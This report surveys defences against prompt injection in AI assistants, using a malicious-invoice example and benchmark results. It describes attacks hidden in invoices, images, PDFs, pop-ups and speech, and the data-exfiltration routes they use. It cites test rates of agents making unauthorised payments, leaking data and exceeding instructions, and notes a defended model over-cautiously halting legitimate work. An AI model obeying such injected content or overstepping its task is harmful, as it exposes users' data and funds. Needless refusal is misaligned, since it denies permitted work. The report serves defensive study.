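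The result assumes that prompts form a continuous space, but text is made of separate tokens. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every malicious invoice with the same error message does this without removing anything the bookkeeper wanted. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover training, filters that reject prompts, output checks, or human review.

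*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows how to construct language models for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that the models people use are like the constructed ones.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an argument closer to OpenAI's. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as that a manager has approved a payment. An agent that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones, so no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. The paper presents this as an informal argument, and it assumes that the agent can't verify the claim. It doesn't apply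 to a firm that phones the manager or looks up the supplier's bank details in its own records.

These results are good reasons to distrust a vendor who promises that a filter or a trained model alone will give perfect protection. David C gives buyers the same advice. However, none of the results gives a minimum failure rate for an assistant that a firm might buy.

### Removing one capability

Even if some attacks will succeed, a builder can limit what they achieve. This is the basis for Willison's rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one system. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker completely.

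It is hard to close every route by which data can leave. An assistant that can't send mail may still be able to load a picture from a website or show the user a link, and either can carry data in its address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, and reports that vendors usually responded by closing the route. When OpenAI's software detects that information from a ChatGPT conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

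A vendor can do this only for its own product. Many assistants now accept tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A user who combines one company's mailbox tool with another's web browser can give an assistant all three capabilities without noticing. Willison sees no safe option for these users except to avoid the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule and widens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

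- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

Willison's rule is about stolen data, but Meta's property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Applied to the bookkeeper's assistant, the rule gives three possible designs:

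| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the bookkeeper gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opens files and mail only from trusted senders | Help with invoices from new suppliers |
| B | Reads the invoice in a session with no access to her mailbox or the firm's files | Comparison with earlier invoices and payments |
| C | Reads everything, but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after she approves it | Replies and payments without her involvement |

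Removing C probably suits her best, since most of the job is reading invoices and comparing them with the records. Approval is safer here than a list of trusted recipients, because such a list would include regular suppliers and the supplier may be the attacker.

An agent can also change designs during a session, as long as the change breaks the chain from attacker to private data to the outside. For example, the assistant might look up a new supplier on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the firm's records. Meta does not claim the rule prevents every harm. The bookkeeper may still get a false summary, or approve a bad action without reading the warning.

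### Lowering privileges to those of the author

David C recommends a simpler rule, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

The supplier who wrote the invoice has no right to open the firm's files or send mail from the bookkeeper's account, so the assistant loses both abilities as soon as it opens the PDF. It can still write a summary, but it cannot carry out an instruction in the invoice to send the files. This applies the fix for the compiler and its billing file to the whole session instead of a single file name.

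Like CaMeL's labels, the rule works for any file format because it depends on the source. But the author may be hard to identify. If a screenshot combines the bookkeeper's notes with a stranger's web page, it is safest to keep only the privileges that both of them have. With a live microphone, the assistant would keep only the privileges shared by everyone who might be within earshot.

The rule also stops legitimate work. A supplier has no right to pay itself from the firm's account, so an assistant that has read the supplier's invoice can't pay it. The bookkeeper would have to start the payment herself or use a separate session that receives only details she has checked.

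### Sandboxes and logs

A sandbox can isolate a whole agent as well as a file parser. Meta suggests running a web-browsing agent in a sandbox where the browser starts without the user's saved logins. OpenAI advises people to use its browser agent logged out whenever the task allows. It also recommends narrow requests, because telling an agent to read the mail and do whatever is needed makes it easier for an attacker to manipulate.

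Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of permissions in the company's programming agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The bookkeeper's assistant needs the network to read her mail, so it could only be partly isolated.

Logs can help a firm notice an attack and work out what happened. David C suggests recording tool use and perhaps everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early attempts. The firm won't see those attempts if the attacker perfected the attack on a private copy of the same product. To be useful for photographs and recordings, a log has to keep the original file as well as the extracted words.

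### Asking the user first

All these rules rely on human confirmation when a task needs more than they allow. Confirmation can fail because the agent doesn't ask for it or because the person approves without thinking.

OpenAI measured the agent's part in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project management software. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. They test carelessness in general and aren't specifically tests of prompt injection. Each model worked with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to pause and ask the user. These are the shares of cases with a harmful or unauthorised outcome:

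| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the older model's failures but barely changed Astra's, which were already rare. For Astra, it reduced unauthorized payments but not leaks of private data, which were the harm in the original invoice attack. The policy also works only if the model follows it. A fixed rule in the mail software that holds every message with an attachment until the user approves it would work even if an attacker controlled the model.

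Human approval looks like a weaker safeguard. By March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were accepting 93% of its permission requests. By that August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they don't approve everything.

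To test attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline security researchers call approval fatigue. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so the study may understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, a real bookkeeper would have to be several times more attentive than these testers for her approval to be a dependable safeguard.

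People's own accounts of their behaviour are only slightly more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

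Many users turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

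Fatigue isn't the whole explanation, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests were in plain language and the study took about 11 minutes. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those that went beyond the request. Of these people, 21% allowed a public post, 35% allowed the assistant to read bank transactions, and 88% allowed a phone call to the airport.

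Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them. The groups aren't fully comparable, since these participants saw a request only where they had chosen to be asked, but being asked didn't make them strict. The unrequested actions in Yan's study came from the assistant, not an attacker. Participants approved them because they seemed helpful, and a competent fraudster would also try to make harmful actions seem helpful.

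For the bookkeeper, this favours a few informative approval requests over many routine ones. "Send 14 payroll files to an address you have never written to?" gives her a reason to stop, whereas a request to "use the mail tool" doesn't, especially if it is the fiftieth that day.

Anthropic has gone further and made a second model the usual reviewer in Claude Code. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. If the bookkeeper's assistant worked this way, the reviewer would receive her request for a summary and the assistant's proposal to email the firm's records to a stranger.

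In the study with the testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warns that it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The check is also a language model, whereas David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on one. But it never reads the invoice, so the attacker's words can reach it only if the deceived assistant writes them into the action.

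## The view that no fixed line divides data from instructions

An invoice is a request for payment. If a bookkeeper asks her AI assistant to summarise one, the assistant should report the amount, the account number and the due date. If she asks it to pay the same invoice, it should use those details to make the payment. Some researchers therefore reject the assumption, made in much of the work on training and enforcement, that a system can sort content into instructions and data before it knows what the user wants.

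Kariyappa and Suh (2026) write in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, "A message is not inherently an instruction or data." In their example, an outsider emails a company to ask when its next model will come out. If a user asks an assistant to summarize new mail, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user asks it to reply to new mail, the question becomes an implied instruction to answer, which conflicts with the company's rule against sharing project details with outsiders.

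They write the instruction part of a message *m* as ψ(*m*, *C*), where *C* is the whole context, so the same message can have an instruction part in one conversation and none in another. The model should collect all the instruction parts and discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking source. An instruction also counts as conflicting if it goes beyond the scope that a higher-ranking source authorised. This rule would block the malicious invoice's instruction, which a simple ranking lets through. But the model then has to work out the scope of every request, which users seldom state.

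### Format, origin and delegation

People often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. A user tells an agent to install a program by following the developer's setup guide. A software project contains a file that tells coding agents which conventions to use. A tax form states which fields to fill in. An agent that ignored all of these would be of little use. Users also give their own instructions in formats other than typed text, such as speech or a photo of a handwritten to-do list.

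A system could decide what to follow in several ways:

- **By format:** it follows the user's typed, unquoted text, but not files, images, sound or quotations.
- **By origin:** it follows the user's own words, but nobody else's.
- **By delegation:** it follows the user, and follows other content as far as the user has asked it to.

The table applies these rules to the ordinary cases and to two examples from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025): a pasted article that contains a stray request and an internal wiki page that someone has tampered with.

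| Case | Format | Origin | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup guide the user wants followed | Ignores the steps | Ignores the steps | Correct |
| Project file for coding agents | Ignores the file | Ignores the file | Correct if unspoken delegation counts |
| Form that states which fields to fill in | Ignores the form's directions | Ignores the form's directions | Correct |
| Photo of the user's to-do list | Ignores the list | Correct if the system knows who wrote it | Correct |
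| The user's spoken request | Ignores the request | Correct if the system knows her voice | Correct if the system knows her voice |
| The user's speech during live translation | Misses her command to stop | Obeys remarks meant for someone else | Correct |
| Pasted article with a stray request | Obeys the request | Correct if the system can tell what she pasted | Correct if the system can tell what she pasted |
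| Tampered wiki page | Ignores the genuine steps too | Ignores the genuine steps too | Obeys the harmful steps if it takes the delegation literally |

Format is the worst sign of authority, as live translation shows. Since June 2025, OpenAI has let paying ChatGPT users ask its voice mode to translate a conversation until they tell it to stop, for example between an English speaker and a waiter in Brazil. If the user asks the waiter for the bill, the assistant should only translate her words, but if she tells it to stop translating, it should obey, even though both requests are in the same voice and the same recording. The waiter's replies are in that recording too, and the assistant should only translate them.

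An advantage of the origin rule is that software can apply it without interpreting anything. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that an authenticated channel, never the meaning of the content, should determine what counts as a command. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that never following instructions in data may be too restrictive, because much of an agent's value comes from acting on new information when the user's request is incomplete.

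Delegation comes closest to what users want, but it requires interpreting their request. If a model does this after reading the file, an attacker can try to influence the interpretation. *ToolFence* (2026) limits this danger by deriving permissions from the user's authenticated request and checking each tool call against them. An agent can then follow a website's login steps without giving the website any wider authority.

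A company can give a tool more authority than the user. In an example from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a company instructs its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker before carrying out requests. The checker's refusal overrides the user's request because the company gave the checker that role. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision has no such authority.

### When the Model Spec asks the user

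OpenAI's default rule lets users and developers delegate authority to outside content, and users often do so implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI tells the model to consider where an instruction came from and how much the user probably knows about it. A file in the current project deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

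The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and prominently tell the user that it did.

A prompt in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) similarly treats content an agent was told to retrieve as more relevant than content it found by chance. It also forbids actions requested only in tool outputs, which, taken literally, would stop an agent from carrying out even the first step of a setup guide.

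Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but ignore any that affect substance. The preferences include requests for a thank-you line and free shipping. In the correct reply, the assistant includes the thank-you line but refuses free shipping. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) suggests that models can have trouble following such limits. It describes a way of marking data inside a model, but the marking stopped working when a developer told the model to follow the steps in a document. When the developer also forbade a particular output that those steps would produce, the model behaved inconsistently across six nearly identical tests.

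In the pasted-article example, a user wants to email her team a summary of productivity tips. The text she pastes includes a request to search her mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Because the pasted text has no quotation marks around it, the request looks like her own. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the request, and send nothing unless she asks again.

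In the wiki example, a user tells the assistant to carry out new security procedures from the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now mixes genuine updates with steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Although the user delegated authority to this page and the assistant has opened the right one, it should stop and ask, because she probably didn't mean to authorise those steps.

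A model should ask the user before acting when *qH* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that the user doesn't want the action, *H* is the harm it would then do and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500, which easily justifies a short question, but a 30% chance of choosing the wrong greeting in an email doesn't.

This calculation assumes the user's answer is reliable. She knows whether she meant to forward her social security number, but she may not know any more than the assistant does about who edited the wiki. The company's IT department would be a better source for that.

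The model also has to notice that there is something to ask about. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions about matters such as capitalisation and file locations. The instructions came from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool and a saved note, and the tests varied their position, role and label while keeping the text fixed. The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Layout, which has little to do with a user's wishes, can therefore strongly affect which instruction a model follows. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. The stakes were low and the models were not the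 strongest available, so this doesn't show that a leading model would stay silent about a conflict over a payment.

### Measuring separation

Researchers who want to know how well a model separates instructions from data need a definition that they can test. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed one. They treat the model as a function *g* with one input for instructions and another for data. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and an unrelated instruction *x*, called a probe, the separation score is

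sep = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here + joins two pieces of text, *D* measures how much the model's possible answers differ between the two arrangements, and E is the average over many examples. A model that treats the probe the same way in both places scores zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the practical version checks whether a telltale word appears in the output. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe, and will almost never appear if it only classifies the passage. The separation score covers only the probes whose word appears when they are placed among the instructions. It is the share of those probes whose word is absent when they are placed in the data. Suppose a model answers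 80 of 100 probes placed among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of probes it answers when they are among the instructions, is 80%.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 had separation scores between 13% and 73% on 9,160 examples. Explicitly telling GPT-4 which part of its input to obey raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are now old, but Zverev and colleagues later used the same test to evaluate ASIDE.

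The test covers only single exchanges with harmless, off-task probes. It also puts instructions in the system message and data in the user message. Developers train models to obey users too, so some of the low scores may reflect that training. The larger problem for this debate is that the experimenter decides in advance which text is data, and the right response to a probe in that text is always to ignore it, so an agent that refused to follow any setup guide could get a perfect score.

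The score also misses false statements. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that installs one product because of a false claim about its competitor. The claim contains no instruction, and "the model processes our sentence as data, which is the problem". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes more generally that a model can't act on data without the data influencing its output.

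### Testing for both kinds of mistake

Some 2026 work also counts the opposite mistake, in which an agent ignores outside information it should use. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found it in models trained to resist injection. In one case, a user asked for a password change and told the agent to finish without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and completed the change, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues suggest this happened because training had often penalised following instructions in tool outputs and seldom rewarded it.

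Their alternative doesn't require anyone to divide content into instructions and data. If *c* is a clean context and *c̃* is the same context with an attack added, the goal is

*B*_defended(*c̃*) ≡ *B*_original(*c*)

where *B* is the model's behaviour for the rest of the task. The defended model should do what the original would have done had the attacker added nothing. To train for this, the original model invents tasks that depend on legitimate guidance from tools, solves them, and writes attacks to insert. A copy then learns to reproduce the original's word-by-word probabilities with and without the attacks.

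One of their tests was AgentDyn, in which outside content can contain both attacks and instructions that the agent needs. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B, compared with SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign:

| AgentDyn | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
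| RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

A model can therefore learn to resist attacks without treating all outside guidance as suspect. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. The method also preserves any mistakes the original model made on clean inputs.

Safeguards outside the model can also treat influence as authority. Some guardrails estimate how much each source contributed to an action and treat the action as suspicious when outside content contributed more than the user. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The account number the agent looks up has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient.

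Outside influence on an agent's action is useful evidence of an attack, but it doesn't show what the user permitted. Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases in which the action and the user's permission stayed the same and only the source of one value changed. Moving the value from the user's request to a legitimate tool made the action score as more like an attack in all 24. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did. AttriGuard, a guardrail that reruns the agent with outside influence weakened, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in live tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, it cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%.

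### Clear cases and difficult ones

Defenders can accept that the boundary depends on the task and still argue that most harmful cases are clear. No sensible reading of "summarise this invoice" includes sending the firm's files to a stranger. A system can block such actions, allow the plainly harmless ones and ask about the rest. In a similar example from *ToolFence*, an agent summarising a chat reads a message telling it to fetch a private document and send it out. The system can easily stop this because the task doesn't require tools for fetching or sending documents.

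Models also seem better at recognising conflicts between instructions than at acting on them. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. As the conversation between the two instructions grew from one exchange to eight, the share of replies that obeyed the English rule fell from 61.7% to zero. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the model was almost always right. Adding a second copy of the model that only looked for conflicts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 3.69% to zero, without making the agent less useful.

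The reply is weaker when an attack resembles the task. If the bookkeeper asks her assistant to pay an invoice, it has to read the file and use the payment tool whether or not the account number is fraudulent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which providers who controlled only the content about their own products could steer an assistant's recommendations without changing any product facts or gaining extra permissions. If the bookkeeper asked for help choosing a supplier, such a recommendation would fall within the task she had set.

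## Does protection carry over from text to images, PDFs and audio?

The bookkeeper's supplier could send the invoice as a photograph or leave a voicemail. Software that assigns trust by a file's origin treats both the same way, but developers have mostly built and tested filters and models' trained resistance on typed text. How well these defenses work on other formats depends on the format and on what the attacker puts in the file.

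### Readable instructions and imperceptible signals

An attacker can put a worded instruction in another format, such as text in a photograph or speech in a recording. People may overlook it, but anyone who noticed it would recognise it as an instruction. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* study of vision-language models in oncology, Clusmann and colleagues put small or low-contrast instructions into medical images. A doctor could easily miss these instructions, but they are still words, so OpenAI's rule that instructions in multimodal data have no authority covers them.

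Other attacks contain no instruction. The attacker changes an image's pixels or a recording's waveform too slightly for people to notice, but in a way chosen to change the model's output. This can work because the model computes on numbers derived from the pixels or the sound, and many small changes to those numbers can add up to a large change in the output. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave an early demonstration with images and sounds in 2023. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies the threat to models that take speech as input.

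A rule about instructions in data doesn't cover this failure, because there is no instruction for a trained model to ignore or for a filter to flag. Results from WAInjectBench, a 2026 comparison of detectors for web agents, are consistent with this. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises them: some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible alterations but largely failed when the instruction was implicit or the alteration imperceptible.

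A permission check still works when an image's pixels have been altered, because it applies to the action the AI system tries to take, not to the file. But it can't stop the altered image from making a summary wrong when a bookkeeper reads it.

Most of the defence research concerns readable instructions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note that attacks on web agents through altered pixels often rely on the model's weights or a substitute model. Results on open models are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on a commercial product whose weights are secret.

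### The same words as text and as a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), the best direct comparison, found that readable instructions were less dangerous in images than in text, despite images' reputation for getting past a model's defences. It began with harmless conflicts, such as one instruction to answer in French and another to answer in German. The researchers typed one instruction and put the other in an image, varying the order and which instruction was in which format. The 21 pairs, each tested in every arrangement over five runs, came to 420 queries for each of six models.

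The models could read instructions in images. When given only one instruction, they followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or shown in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they followed the typed one more often, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6.

The group then tried injections on ten models, giving each the same untrusted content either as text or as a plain black-on-white image. One test combined four document-reading tasks with 14 unwanted tool calls, and the other was AgentDojo. They also pooled the attacks found by two automated attackers and by seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task, and replayed them all in both formats on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Six models took part in all three tests. The figures are the percentages of cases in which an attack succeeded:

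| Model | Documents, text | Documents, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
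| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

None of the ten models was more vulnerable to the image than to the text, but the size of the difference varies too much to rely on. Under the pooled attacks, the difference nearly disappears for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where it would amount to one case out of 42. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded almost every time in both formats.

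Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what it is asked. This training uses mostly typed requests, while images appear as things to describe or answer questions about. A comparison of four open models before and after this stage partly supports the explanation. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of injections from 2.4% to 69.0% in text, but only from 0% to 4.8% in images. The largest of the four, InternVL3.5-38B, already had a gap before tuning, with success rates of 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images, so instruction tuning can't be the whole cause.

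The gap may also shrink as models improve. When the group fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions written in images, with no attacks in the training data, injections through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers who train models to follow a user's handwritten note on a screenshot, or to operate a computer by reading the screen, may weaken this accidental protection.

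Images are known as a security risk mainly because of jailbreaks, since models answer some requests in an image that they would refuse in text. This is compatible with the finding that injections usually work less well in images. Refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviors, and if a model learned both mainly from text, both will be weaker for images. Weaker refusal then helps a user attempting a jailbreak, while weaker instruction-following usually hinders an outsider attempting an injection.

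The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to resist injections in text also protects it against injections in images. In tests by Chen and colleagues, text-only training with SecPO protected Qwen3.6-27B against attacks through images, but text-only training with Meta-SecAlign did not. The two methods differ in both the loss and the strength of the training attacks, so the comparison can't show which difference made the protection carry over. The team also switched off the model's reasoning mode, which many agents use.

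Protection may also depend on whether an application labels an image as part of the user's message or as a tool result. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that even the strongest vision models it tested were vulnerable to images placed in the user's message. The paper predicts that attacks would be less effective in a tool result, but did not test this.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots may benefit because models are less likely to follow written instructions in images than in text. But the agent also has to act on what it sees, since it can only do its work through buttons and menus.

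VPI-Bench (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents with pop-ups, emails and chat messages that openly state the attacker's task. Warnings in the agent's instructions gave limited or no protection. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried a less obvious attack, in which a pop-up looks like an ordinary website notice and only the page's code shows where its button leads.

One experiment compared an agent that received only screenshots with one that also received a list of the page's interactive elements. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Each agent was tested three times on each of 180 pages, which covered every combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% with the other. The list didn't help much, probably because it gave each element's role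 and label but not its destination.

Among defences tuned to explicit commands, several stopped nearly all of VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups, but most made little or no difference when the pop-up looked like a routine notice. A filter can't simply reject every request for a click, because genuine cookie banners and login pages contain the same request.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on screenshots from ten mobile apps, with eleven attacker goals, and found every agent vulnerable. The visual realism of the injected content did not predict whether an attack would work, so a filter that looks for visual flaws would be unreliable. Each test covered only one screenshot and one step, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice its mistake later.

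Comparing percentages across these tests is a poor way to rank agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, but a model's good score on one benchmark was a poor guide to its scores on the others.

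### PDFs whose text and pages disagree

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) collected 25 kinds of mismatch between the text that software extracts from a PDF and the page that a person sees, and tested them on 16 PDF programs. Every kind affected at least one program. Ten of the programs both display PDFs and extract their text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of these, but the text it extracted still differed from what it displayed in nine of the 25 cases.

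They also sent the files to the March 2026 versions of seven commercial AI services. The planted content consisted of false statements and wrong answers, not commands, so the test measured whether a model treated the extracted text as true. All seven did so for some files, ranging from 12 of the 25 kinds of file with Gemini 3 to 21 with GPT-5.4. A kind counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most of those counted worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs without the mismatch, no model reported the planted content.

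OpenAI and Anthropic say their systems supply page images along with the extracted text. Yet 21 kinds of file misled GPT-5.4, and 15 misled Claude Sonnet 4.6. If both models did receive the images, an accurate view of the page was not enough to make them reject the wrong text.

Reading only the page image did work. In Google's web chat, none of the 25 kinds misled Gemini when the document had one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages. This is consistent with the product switching from page images to extracted text for long files, perhaps to save money, without telling the user. The bookkeeper's two-page invoice would have been safer on its own than at the end of a long bundle.

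The software that prepares the file seems to matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability but were vulnerable to the same 15 kinds of mismatch. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 kinds through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem. In two popular desktop applications, mismatches also put the wrong text into the model's context, with 16 kinds doing so in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio.

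In some of the files, all the text was visible, but extraction returned the words in a different order or as different characters. In an invoice, this could attach an amount to the wrong line. Removing hidden text or refusing to follow a file's instructions doesn't help here, because these files contain neither hidden text nor instructions.

### Speech

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues repeated their document test with synthetic speech in place of text and gave the models no transcript. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The Qwen comparison is slightly uneven because the service rejected one of the seven text attacks before it reached the model. The researchers used fixed attacks and clear synthetic voices, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

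Spoken commands may have less effect than typed ones partly because models are generally worse at following speech. *Do What I Say* (2026) compared matched spoken and typed instructions on nine kinds of task. When the output was text, models did significantly worse with spoken instructions than with typed ones.

Speech can make models more susceptible to misleading suggestions. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured how often audio models accepted such suggestions. On school mathematics problems with strongly biased feedback, changing the instruction before the question from text to synthetic speech raised GPT-4o-Mini's susceptibility score from 2.19 to 14.43 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 3.23 to 14.02. The paper tested excessive agreement, not prompt injection, but its results are a reason not to treat speech as a generally safer format.

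A spoken command injected into a recording can also do harm even when the model doesn't follow it. For *Erase the Injected Region* (October 2026), Hong, Ma and colleagues inserted such commands into recordings that a user had asked a question about. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model, answered 60.6% of the questions correctly with clean recordings and 25.9% with the attacked ones. It followed the command, even partly, in only 18.4% of cases, so the attack success rate alone would miss much of the harm to a user who needs the right answer.

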